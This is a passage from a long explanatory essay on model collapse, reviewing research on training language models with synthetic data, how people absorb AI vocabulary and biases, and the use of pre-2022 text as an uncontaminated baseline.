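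Hintze and colleagues compare their lighthouses to the stories that human societies share, citing Little Red Riding Hood as a tale that evolved independently on several continents. But the study they cite is a phylogeny, a family tree that traces versions of the tale to common ancestors. Similar stories may be widespread because people carried them from place to place, not only because human minds favour them. Similarly, two AI models may produce similar pictures because they share training data or because their designs bias them towards similar images. Hintze and colleagues propose varying the training data to find out.

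They also suspect that their loop converged partly because no one was responding to it. In drawing experiments they cite, people who could react to each other's pictures kept more variety than people who only passed pictures along a chain. Their own experiment had no condition with a person in the loop, so they could not test this.

Griffiths and Kalish's proof also leaves out invention, which is a larger omission. Its learners choose from a fixed list of languages, and a language with a prior probability of zero can never appear. People add to the list, as professional Go players did when they developed new moves after AlphaGo. A chain of learners whose list of possible moves was fixed in 2015 could not have represented those new moves.

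## Whether keeping human data in the mix prevents the harm

Most of the experiments on lost variety discarded the human data after the first round. Developers have little reason to do that, since they still have the books and web pages they collected in 2021 and can add each new crawl to them. The alternative to replacing the old data is accumulation, which means adding each round's synthetic data to it and training the next model on everything.

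*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing earlier training data with model output and adding the output to that data. Models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but most stayed about as good as they were when it accumulated. This finding is solid for average error but much weaker for rare traits, and it does not cover errors that are all in the same direction.

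### Why old data limits the error

The proof concerns linear regression. In the first round, people supply a batch of examples, each with an input and a slightly noisy answer. A model fits these examples and produces new noisy answers for the same inputs, which become the next batch. Let $v$ be the first model's expected squared error.

Under replacement, the model in round $n$ copies its predecessor and adds a fresh random error $e_n$. Random errors in unrelated directions add up by their squares, so the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is $nv$. Under accumulation, a fit to the older batches alone would reproduce the previous model exactly. Only the newest batch contains the fresh error, and that batch is just $1/n$ of the data. The model's weights therefore move by

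$$\hat w_n - \hat w_{n-1} = \frac{e_n}{n},$$

and the expected squared error is

$$v\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v.$$

The limit holds even though nobody adds any human data after the first round and the human share of the total falls towards zero.

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute each round. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore studied a fixed training budget, where developers keep all the data but train each model on a random sample of constant size. The table compares the regimes, with the first-round error set to 1. The fixed-budget column is an illustration worked out for the simplest task, estimating an average. The other columns are the same for that task.

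| Round | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger synthetic sets | Fixed budget | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.63 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 2.9 | 1.64 |

The third column controls for dataset size, since accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained its advantage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let a purely synthetic dataset grow at the same rate, their language models still got worse, though more slowly, so the limit on error comes from keeping the old data.

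Kazdan and colleagues tested the fixed budget on five tasks, including the training of small language models. The error was between those of replacement and accumulation and usually levelled off, as in the table. They also proved that if models repeatedly fit a bell curve to accumulated data, with 100 new samples a round, the variance (a measure of variety) settles on average at about 98% of its original value, whereas under replacement it shrinks to zero.

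### What the experiments kept and lost

In their language experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and they then trained a new model either on that collection alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far. Models trained only on the latest collection got worse at predicting held-out stories over successive rounds, and one in the eighth round wrote of a grandmother's "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, predictions stayed as good or improved, at both a low and a high sampling temperature.

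However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" text in this experiment was itself synthetic. It also had a small vocabulary and simple plots. The result shows that small models can go on reproducing such stories if the originals stay in the training set, but not whether dialects or minority opinions would survive, because the originals contained hardly any. The language experiment in *Strong Model Collapse*, on the other side of the dispute, has the same problem, because it used a version of TinyStories written by another model, Mixtral.

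The results were less reassuring in the experiment on faces, which started from about 200,000 real photographs. Under replacement, the image generators eventually produced only a single face. Under accumulation, they still varied the main features, such as gender, but they no longer generated glasses and accessories, and their error kept rising slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore write that accumulation slows collapse in this case. They also mention an earlier study in which a different image generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

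Glasses are a good test because many people wear them, yet they account for little of the difference between one photograph and another. A generator can leave them out and still get most of every picture right, so its average error barely rises.

### Errors that point the same way

The $\pi^2/6$ limit depends on each round's error being random, so that later errors partly cancel earlier ones. A consistent lean does not cancel. Suppose, as an illustration, that every model uses some turn of phrase one percentage point more often than its training data does. Under accumulation, the excess after $n$ rounds is

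$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n$$

percentage points. That comes to 2.9 points after 10 rounds and 5.2 after 100, and the sum has no limit. If AI text grew so fast that every round doubled the archive, the excess would reach 5.5 points after only 10 rounds. Accumulation slows the drift a great deal compared with replacement, where it would be 10 points by then, but it never stops it.

A steady supply of new human text would limit the harm. The bias bound of Taori and Hashimoto, described earlier, stays finite as long as people write a constant share of the new data. A fixed archive of human text gives no such guarantee, because its share of the total falls as new data is added.

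Biases of this kind can also arise from the mathematics of fitting a model. The $\pi^2/6$ proof requires more examples than adjustable weights. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) finds that when the models generating the data were themselves trained on too few examples, their output introduces a bias even if the data contains no noise. Xu and colleagues found that biased estimates speed up collapse.

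### Can a small synthetic share do lasting damage?

Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that mixing in real data does not generally solve the problem. They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training. A fraction $p$ of the examples is synthetic, and its answers follow a wrong rule that differs from the true one by a mean squared amount $c^2$. A model fitted to the mixture lands a fraction $p$ of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. With $n$ examples, $d$ weights and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error is roughly

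$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at $p^2c^2$ unless developers remove nearly all the synthetic examples. The theory sets no threshold below which the share of synthetic data is safe. The one item in 1,000 mentioned earlier and the 1% in the paper's first version are only examples.

"Strong" describes how persistent the effect is, but the effect can be tiny. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal 1, a synthetic share of 1% leaves a floor of 0.0001, and a developer would need 10,000 examples per weight before the first term fell that low. At a share of 24%, close to what Visokay and colleagues estimate for web pages, the floor is about 0.06, and the first term reaches it with 17 examples per weight. A warning based on the 1% case is correct in theory but probably irrelevant in practice. The 24% case would matter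 if web text behaved like regression data.

This theorem is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' because the two rest on different assumptions. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' chain of models, synthetic data is wrong only because earlier models learned from limited samples, so larger batches make it more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch between synthetic and real data that stays fixed however much data there is. The disagreement is over which assumption better describes AI text. For spelling and well-documented facts, the gap between model and human writing has presumably narrowed as models improved. For style, a fixed gap seems more realistic, because preference tuning and low temperatures are used to move a model's output away from its training data, and a larger training set would not undo that.

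In their own language experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and regenerated stories. Even moderate amounts of regenerated text slowed the improvement that comes with more data. The result is inconclusive because the error was still falling when the experiment ended. They expect it to flatten out eventually, or at least to fall very slowly.

### Eight definitions of collapse

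Some of the dispute is only about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject for *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of the term. Many of the papers never stated the definition they used. The table shows how Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues apply the eight definitions to the regression example.

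| "Model collapse" means that ... | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| average error on real data rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| average error rises at all | yes | yes |
| average error grows without limit | yes | no |
| variety shrinks towards zero | no | no |
| extra data helps less than it should | yes | yes |
| whole groups in the data vanish or blur together | no | no |
| rare items disappear | no | no |
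| models produce things unlike any real data | no | no |

An error that settles 64% above its starting value is a collapse by the second definition and a success by the third. This difference in definitions has already caused one public disagreement. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing mixture of faces, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They reported a collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

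A single paper can also switch between definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define it through lost tails and merged groups, then prove that the error of a repeatedly fitted bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the average moving ever further from its starting point, not from the vanishing variance, so reading the theorem as a statement about rare items gets the cause wrong.

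Even if researchers agreed on definitions, they would still disagree about the facts. The "no" entries for variety and rare items provide little evidence about language, because linear regression has no equivalent of dialects that could be lost. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody had connected the accumulation results to any notion of collapse except average error. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they expect models to lose rare material found in real data, at an unknown rate.

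By one calculation, if each model simply copied the frequencies in a sample, then with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That is reassuring about that outcome, but the rarest material can still disappear in a single round.

Schaeffer and colleagues weighted each study by how realistic they found its assumptions. Several of them had also worked on the accumulation studies, so they were partly judging their own work. Other researchers remain unconvinced. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse yet.

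### How much synthetic text is too much?

Differences in how researchers made the synthetic text explain why experiments on mixing ratios seem to contradict each other. In the largest, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a project led from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained many hundreds of models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the data came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and the rest was synthetic. To make the synthetic text, a model either rewrote web pages, as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from a few keywords.

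Training on rewritten pages alone worked no better than training on ordinary web pages. A mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages worked much better than either alone, and with large amounts of data, models trained on it reached the same error five to ten times faster. Synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse than web pages. For a one-billion-parameter model, a one-third share of textbooks began to help after about 20 billion tokens, while a two-thirds share did worse than web pages alone. High synthetic shares hurt larger models more.

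The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because unfiltered web pages are full of junk. Kang and colleagues liken rewriting to aggressive filtering, so the gain might be smaller against a carefully cleaned collection of human text. This also helps explain why synthetic data can help so little in the theory in *Strong Model Collapse*, where the real data matches the test perfectly.

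Generated data can help when original data is scarce. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of original and newly generated examples. The originals came from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated answers written mostly by language models, so the "real" data was again largely synthetic. With 1,024 or fewer original examples, adding about 1,000 generated ones improved the result. With more originals, adding generated examples almost always made the result worse, and removing them all sometimes helped more than doubling the original data.

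In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained language models from scratch with different shares of synthetic data and report that the models tended to perform worse as that share rose. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models and found that performance was stable up to a 20% synthetic share and declined faster above 30%. They replaced human examples one for one with unfiltered generated ones. Their thresholds need independent confirmation, because the paper names no research institution and wrongly describes the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues as being about images.

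There is probably no single safe percentage, because the right share depends on the quality and amount of the original text and on the size of the model. The figure of about 30% from Kang and colleagues applies to rewritten web pages in one round of training. None of these tests followed a mixture through many rounds, in which models would rewrite pages that earlier models had already rewritten.

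### Synthetic text by design

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi models pioneered the use of textbook-style synthetic data in initial training. The developers of a later version, Phi-4, argued that such data improves reasoning once ordinary web text stops helping much, though they acknowledged that it provides weaker factual grounding and may lead the model to invent facts. Kang and colleagues also report that in 2025 Meta described a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents NVIDIA's general framework for generating several kinds of synthetic data. Its references include NVIDIA's collections of artificial personas, which the company uses in training its Nemotron models.

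This practice differs from the loops in the collapse experiments because developers can select, check and direct what the model writes. A program can run generated code or check the answer to a generated sum, and discard the failures. These checks add information the generating model did not have. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse and may make the model improve instead of decline.

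Verification works less well for culture. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but no comparable tool can confirm that a story has an acceptable range of voices.

Rewriting is a more direct concern because it removes the writer's wording even if it keeps the facts, as when a model turns an Aberdeen fisherman's page into encyclopedic English. If a third of the training text is rewritten this way, the next model learns from a lot of prose in one style, however many people wrote the originals. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary web text covered the widest range of words and was closest to their test texts in word frequency, yet models trained on mixtures with rewritten text had lower error. A developer who chooses the mixture with the lowest error may therefore lose some range of vocabulary without noticing.

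### Why capable models don't rule out drift

Leading models kept improving at mathematics, programming and factual questions between 2022 and 2026, while AI's share of the web grew. That would have been hard if even small amounts of AI text ruined new models. The improvement is therefore good evidence against imminent collapse, if collapse means that models become useless. It is weaker evidence that AI text on the web is harmless, because developers also filtered it, kept older data and added material they had checked.

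Capability tests reveal even less about culture, because they mostly ask questions with right answers. A model can solve every equation correctly and still use the same metaphor in every poem. Perplexity, which reflects a model's average error on human text, is a broader measure, but small changes in style barely affect it. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words, and a model comes to use it 20 times. By the standard formula for such a mismatch, a perplexity of 34 rises to 34.0001. If the model doubled its use of 1,000 such words, so that they made up 2% of its text instead of 1%, perplexity would still only reach about 34.1, and readers would notice the change long before it was clear from the perplexity score.

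The same training step can improve a model and cause drift. Preference tuning makes a model more helpful but also makes its answers more alike. Training on rewritten web pages lowers its error but also makes its prose more uniform. A developer who judges each step by usefulness has good reason to take it.

### A target that stays still

The results on both sides assume that human text has a fixed distribution and measure a model's error as its distance from that distribution. In the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the true weights do not change between rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues measure their error floor from a fixed true rule. Kang and colleagues tested their models on text collections published before ChatGPT. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long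 as the information ultimately comes only from stable sources.

Living writers are not a stable source of human data if they pick up habits from AI. Take again the imaginary word that a model uses 40 times per million and people use 10 times. If people's usage later rises to 20, the gap narrows from 30 to 20, and the model scores better on newly written test text even though it hasn't changed. New human text would also pull the next model towards 20 rather than back to 10.

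## How people carry AI habits into their own work

The indirect route from AI to training data depends on carry-over, in which people use words or make judgements they learned from AI even when working without it. Carry-over matters for human baselines because it changes the people researchers would use as a reference. Finished text rarely shows whether the writer had AI help, so the best evidence of carry-over comes from conversation and laboratory experiments.

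### AI's favourite words in conversation

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. It found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in both. Speakers often prepare their talks in writing, though, and ChatGPT may have helped with some of them.

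In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for unscripted speech in English-language podcasts. The paper has since been extended to cover podcasts up to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, then removed those that sounded scripted, using a classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and corrections. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours.

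To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had OpenAI's models polish older human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. They then estimated how often people would have used these words without ChatGPT. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the word's frequency as closely as possible until ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is any gap between the word and its control that opened after the release.

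In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). When the researchers repeated the calculation for the comparison words, only about 1 in 100 diverged as strongly. The rise was 32% in education, 31% in business and 9% in a sample across subjects. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly rarer.

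Other words were affected besides "delve". Of the 36 word stems that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, while eight became less common, two of them clearly. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, so people seem to have added to their vocabulary without dropping much from it.

The classifier that removed scripted episodes is right about 90% of the time, so it may have missed some. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, and only those had changed, they would need to contain "delve" more than five times as often as before to explain the whole rise. ChatGPT heavily overused the word, so misclassified scripts could explain part of the rise.

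An experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which they had secretly told to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers chose each person's words at random, so the difference must come from the chatbot. Only 15 people noticed anything about its vocabulary.

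The participants already knew both words and were tested only minutes after the game, so the experiment does not show how long the preference lasts. People copy human partners to a similar degree, and a chatbot differs mainly in how many people it talks to. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with chatbots then spread from person to person. In a network simulated by Yakura and colleagues, a word from one widely connected source reached people who had no contact with that source, though this shows only that such spread is possible.

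### Learning a bias from a machine

People can also pick up biased judgements from AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Because the human answers were inconsistent, the classifier exaggerated their bias, much like the program that tagged every woman in healthcare as a nurse. When the researchers trained it on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it classified every group as more sad.

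New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its tendency and were not copying individual answers.

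Participants who saw other people's answers showed no significant change, but those people had favored one answer only about 55% of the time, so there was less bias to learn. Bias rose by 3.9 percentage points among participants who were told the classifier was a person, compared with 6.4 when it was correctly labeled as AI. It rose by 2.5 points among those who were told that human answers came from AI. Both the classifier's stronger bias and the belief that it was AI therefore seem to matter.

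Carry-over can also improve judgement. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points pushed their own estimates up by about 2 points in 30 trials. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong.

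In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. After viewing these pictures briefly, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. The researchers did not test how long any of these effects lasted. People have few firm convictions about moving dots, so their views may be harder to change on subjects they care about.

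### Writing with the tool switched on

Several well-known findings about AI and human writing concern text that AI partly wrote. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and to draft an email requesting leave. About half of them received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food, and Christmas first for the festival.

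When people wrote with AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (identical texts score 1). The suggestions moved Indian texts towards unaided American ones more than they moved American texts towards unaided Indian ones, though both effects were small. Some Indians who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas essays written with AI tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings.

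The emails show changes beyond the choice of subject. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they wrote with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The significance tests for similarity are less convincing because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

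When Indian participants had suggestions from GPT-4o, an average of 53% of their text came from the model, so some convergence was almost certain. The study shows how a model's defaults can alter what reaches the web. It did not ask the participants to write again without the tool, so it can't show whether they kept any American habits.

### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

A simple comparison of two dates cannot isolate AI's effect. In *Detecting Effects of AI-Mediated Communication on Language Complexity and Sentiment*, Sussman and Carter (2025) compared 970,919 tweets mentioning Donald Trump from autumn 2020 with 20,000 from autumn 2024. The share of positive tweets rose from 29% to 46%, which they see as a sign of AI, though they acknowledge that politics and audiences had changed too. They also point to the narrower range of readability scores in 2024. But the 2020 sample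 was nearly fifty times larger, and larger samples tend to contain more extreme values, so its scores would probably have had a wider range even if nobody's writing had changed.

A group that did not get the tool makes the comparison much stronger. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before those in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay to estimate

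$$\text{effect} = \text{change with access} - \text{change in Australia}.$$

Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the general spread of ChatGPT, cancels out. The method assumes that petitions would have changed in parallel without the launch, as they had before it. An event in only one country, such as the national referendum Australia held during those weeks, could break this assumption. Adding New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results.

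Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. The vocabulary within petitions became slightly more varied, as it did in the Indian essays written with suggestions. Texts can therefore become more alike even as each one uses a wider range of words.

Independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, but those petitions did no better on the site. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI style therefore spread because it was easy to produce, and there was no sign that readers rewarded it.

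The researchers also followed people who wrote more than one petition. Those who gained access between their first and second petitions wrote 39% more the second time, compared with about 6% more for those who had no access either time. This suggests that the overall change did not come from new kinds of users. But the first group had access to the tool when they wrote their second petition, and only petitions written after losing access could show a lasting habit.

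### When the human source moves

Even slight carry-over can add up if each new model differs from current human usage as much as the last one did. Suppose a model differs from average human usage by $\delta$, and people move a fraction $c$ of the way towards it each round, so the human average moves by $c\delta$. If developers tune every new model to sit $\delta$ beyond current usage again, people move another $c\delta$ each time. With $c$ at 0.1, they have moved $2\delta$ after 20 rounds. The bias bound of Taori and Hashimoto no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed human source.

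If the model stays where it is, the gap closes as people approach. They cover a tenth of the remaining distance each round, so after $n$ rounds they have moved

$$\delta\,(1 - 0.9^{n}),$$

which is $0.88\delta$ after 20 rounds and never more than $\delta$.

A more realistic model learns from a mixture. Let a share $h$ of new training text come from people and the rest from the previous model, and let tuning add $\delta$ to the average of that text. If $G$ is the current gap between model and people, the next gap is $(1-h-c)G + \delta$. It settles at

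$$G = \frac{\delta}{h+c}.$$

When $c$ is zero, the formula reduces to $\delta/h$, the limit that Taori and Hashimoto found. When $c$ is greater than zero, the formula still limits how far apart people and the model can be, but not how far they can move together. The last column of the table assumes that people write 65% of new text.

| Round | Human movement if each model keeps its distance | If the model stays put | If models learn from the mixture |
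|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10δ | 0.10δ | 0.10δ |
| 5 | 0.50δ | 0.41δ | 0.62δ |
| 10 | 1.00δ | 0.65δ | 1.29δ |
| 20 | 2.00δ | 0.88δ | 2.62δ |
| 50 | 5.00δ | 0.99δ | 6.62δ |

A developer who compared each model in the last column with current human text would see an almost constant gap, and would need a dated record to detect the movement.

Nobody has measured $c$ for a whole culture. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people moved about 8% of the way toward the biased algorithm in the dots task and about 40% of the way toward the classifier in the faces task. Both figures come from a single session, so the lasting value of $c$ could be close to zero if the effect fades overnight.

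### Why confidence can run away

The lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues concerns how certain people become, whereas the calculation above concerns what they say or choose. In their theory, described earlier, estimates stop converging on the truth once $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, the number of users times the two levels of trust, exceeds 1, because each pass through the loop multiplies recycled confidence by that product.

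If that number is 1.1, recycled confidence grows by 10% per trip and is 117 times as large after 50 trips. Confidence based on new measurements grows only in proportion to time, so new evidence counts for less and less, and the group's early errors become permanent. If the number is 0.9, recycled confidence shrinks by 10% per trip, and new evidence eventually outweighs it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in text, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, for instance on whether population decline is good. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four subjects tested, opinions gathered near one end of the scale.

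The researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority and specified how much to trust it, so some convergence was built in. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, so it cannot show that people would keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, which is what lock-in means. Qiu and colleagues leave this question to future simulations. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge that models gain independently of people could counteract the loop, but they leave open whether these would outweigh it.

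Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real conversations with ChatGPT relies on sudden changes in trend when ChatGPT switched to a new version. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden change is stronger evidence than a difference between two dates. But no group kept the old version, so they had no comparison group like the Australians on Change.org. They propose a randomised trial with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

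### Words that people drop

The podcasts also provide the best evidence against a steady shift towards AI style. "Delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, its use was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology, 30% below in business and 35% below in the sample across subjects (95% confidence interval 7% to 57% below). Comparing only 2022 and 2026 would have missed the rise.

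Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once they knew it as a sign of AI. Avoidance would explain why usage fell below its old level instead of returning to it. But later OpenAI models also removed "delve" from texts they edited, until it was rarer in their output than in human writing, so people may still have been copying the models by using the word less. Publicity about the word and the free release of GPT-4o came at about the same time, so the timing of the decline doesn't favor either explanation.

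Deliberately avoiding words that ChatGPT uses often does not restore the human baseline either, because ChatGPT is still influencing the speaker's choice of words. Avoiding them may also do harm. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners could come to associate such words with low skill, which would put non-native speakers who learned them from AI at a disadvantage.

People also avoid only the AI habits they notice, and hardly anyone in the picture game noticed the chatbot's vocabulary. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention than "delve" and have stayed more common in podcasts. This evidence comes from one group and covers only a few English words, so it is too early to say which pattern is typical.

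Human invention could also change the path. In the illustration above, people can only become more like the model, but Go players responded to AlphaGo partly by inventing moves of their own. Language also changes for reasons unrelated to imitation. In the podcasts, words such as "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, while "prompt" spread because people had started to use chatbots. Such changes would move the human average even if $c$ were zero.

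"Delve" and "meticulous" have no such obvious cause, but ChatGPT might have favoured words that were already becoming fashionable. Yakura and colleagues tested this by pretending that ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. Use of the words ChatGPT favours did not accelerate after those dates, but it did after the real release. An existing fashion is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

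The synthetic controls work only if ChatGPT has not affected the use of the words they are built from, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have. The petition study had the same problem with countries, since Australia could serve as a comparison for only eleven weeks before the tool became available there.

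## What data from before 2022 is good for

Text written before ChatGPT's release cannot have been influenced by ChatGPT, so using it as a baseline avoids the problem of finding an unaffected group for comparison. People who collect such text often compare it to low-background steel, made before the first nuclear explosions.

### Steel from before the bomb

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so after the first nuclear test in July 1945, some of the radioactive fallout in the air ended up in new steel. The radiation made no difference to a bridge or a car, but it could interfere with very sensitive instruments. Builders of particle detectors and whole-body counters, which measure radioactive material inside a person, therefore used older steel as shielding. Some of it came from warships that the German admiral Ludwig von Reuter scuttled in 1919 to keep them from the British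 (The Register, 2025).

The comparison with AI appeared within days of ChatGPT's release. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits an early version to the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald, who suggested on 5 December 2022 that future AI might need training data from before 2022. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, registered the site lowbackgroundsteel.ai and began to list such data. In his announcement, quoted in *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we’re hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025), he explained that the site was meant to point to text, images and video from before the explosion of AI-generated content. The list includes the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public source code that GitHub stored in a former mine on Svalbard in 2020, and a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022.

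### Training new models

Old text keeps rare words, views and facts in the training mix, and developers can select it without a detector. Training on machine output isn't always harmful, though. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, Graham-Cumming recalled that his spam filter from the early 2000s worked well when it trained on its own decisions. But it used only decisions made with fairly high confidence, and spam was easy to tell from ordinary mail.

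Evidence of commercial interest in old text is mixed. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that the book-database company ISBNdb was offering AI developers printed books in bulk and advertising them as free of AI text. According to extracts in Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026), ISBNdb also claimed that books from before 2022 could not contain text written with modern tools to sabotage models. The company withdrew the offer nine days after the report. 404 Media quotes it as saying that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page was "a test of market interest". The offer shows what ISBNdb thought would appeal to AI developers, but not that any of them bought books for that reason.

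In *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam*, Sataua (2026) describes how Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the originals. In *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, Willison (2026) highlights an investigation in which 404 Media had a tracking device placed in an order of about 1,000 books, which ended up at an Amazon AI training facility.

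The Dutch bookseller in Sataua's article received a request for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. A buyer who wanted the most recent books certain to predate ChatGPT might choose those years. But the email gave no purpose, and the company named in it did not answer Sataua's questions. Developers also have other reasons to buy books, since editors have checked them and an American federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books is fair use. None of these reports gives a price, so we can't tell from them whether an early date makes a book more valuable.

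### Checking AI detectors

To find out how often a detector wrongly flags human text, researchers need text that people certainly wrote. Visokay and colleagues used web crawls from before 2022 for this purpose. Suppose, as an illustration, that a university wants to be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 student essays. Even if the detector makes no mistakes in the test, the number of essays $n$ must satisfy

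$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05,$$

which requires about 3,000 essays. They should resemble the essays that the university will later check, since detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Coursework from 2019 could supply them. Essays from 2026 could not, because nobody would know for certain which students had used AI.

A little AI text does more damage when testing a detector than when training a model. If 1% of the supposedly human essays came from a model, a perfect detector would flag them all and appear to have a 1% false positive rate, ten times what the university allows. Public archives can also make the test too easy, because the detector's developers may have trained it on the same texts as examples of human writing. Old, unpublished coursework may therefore be better test material than a famous archive. But it can't be used to measure how often the detector would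 flag the writing of students who have since picked up AI's phrasing.

### Following changes in language

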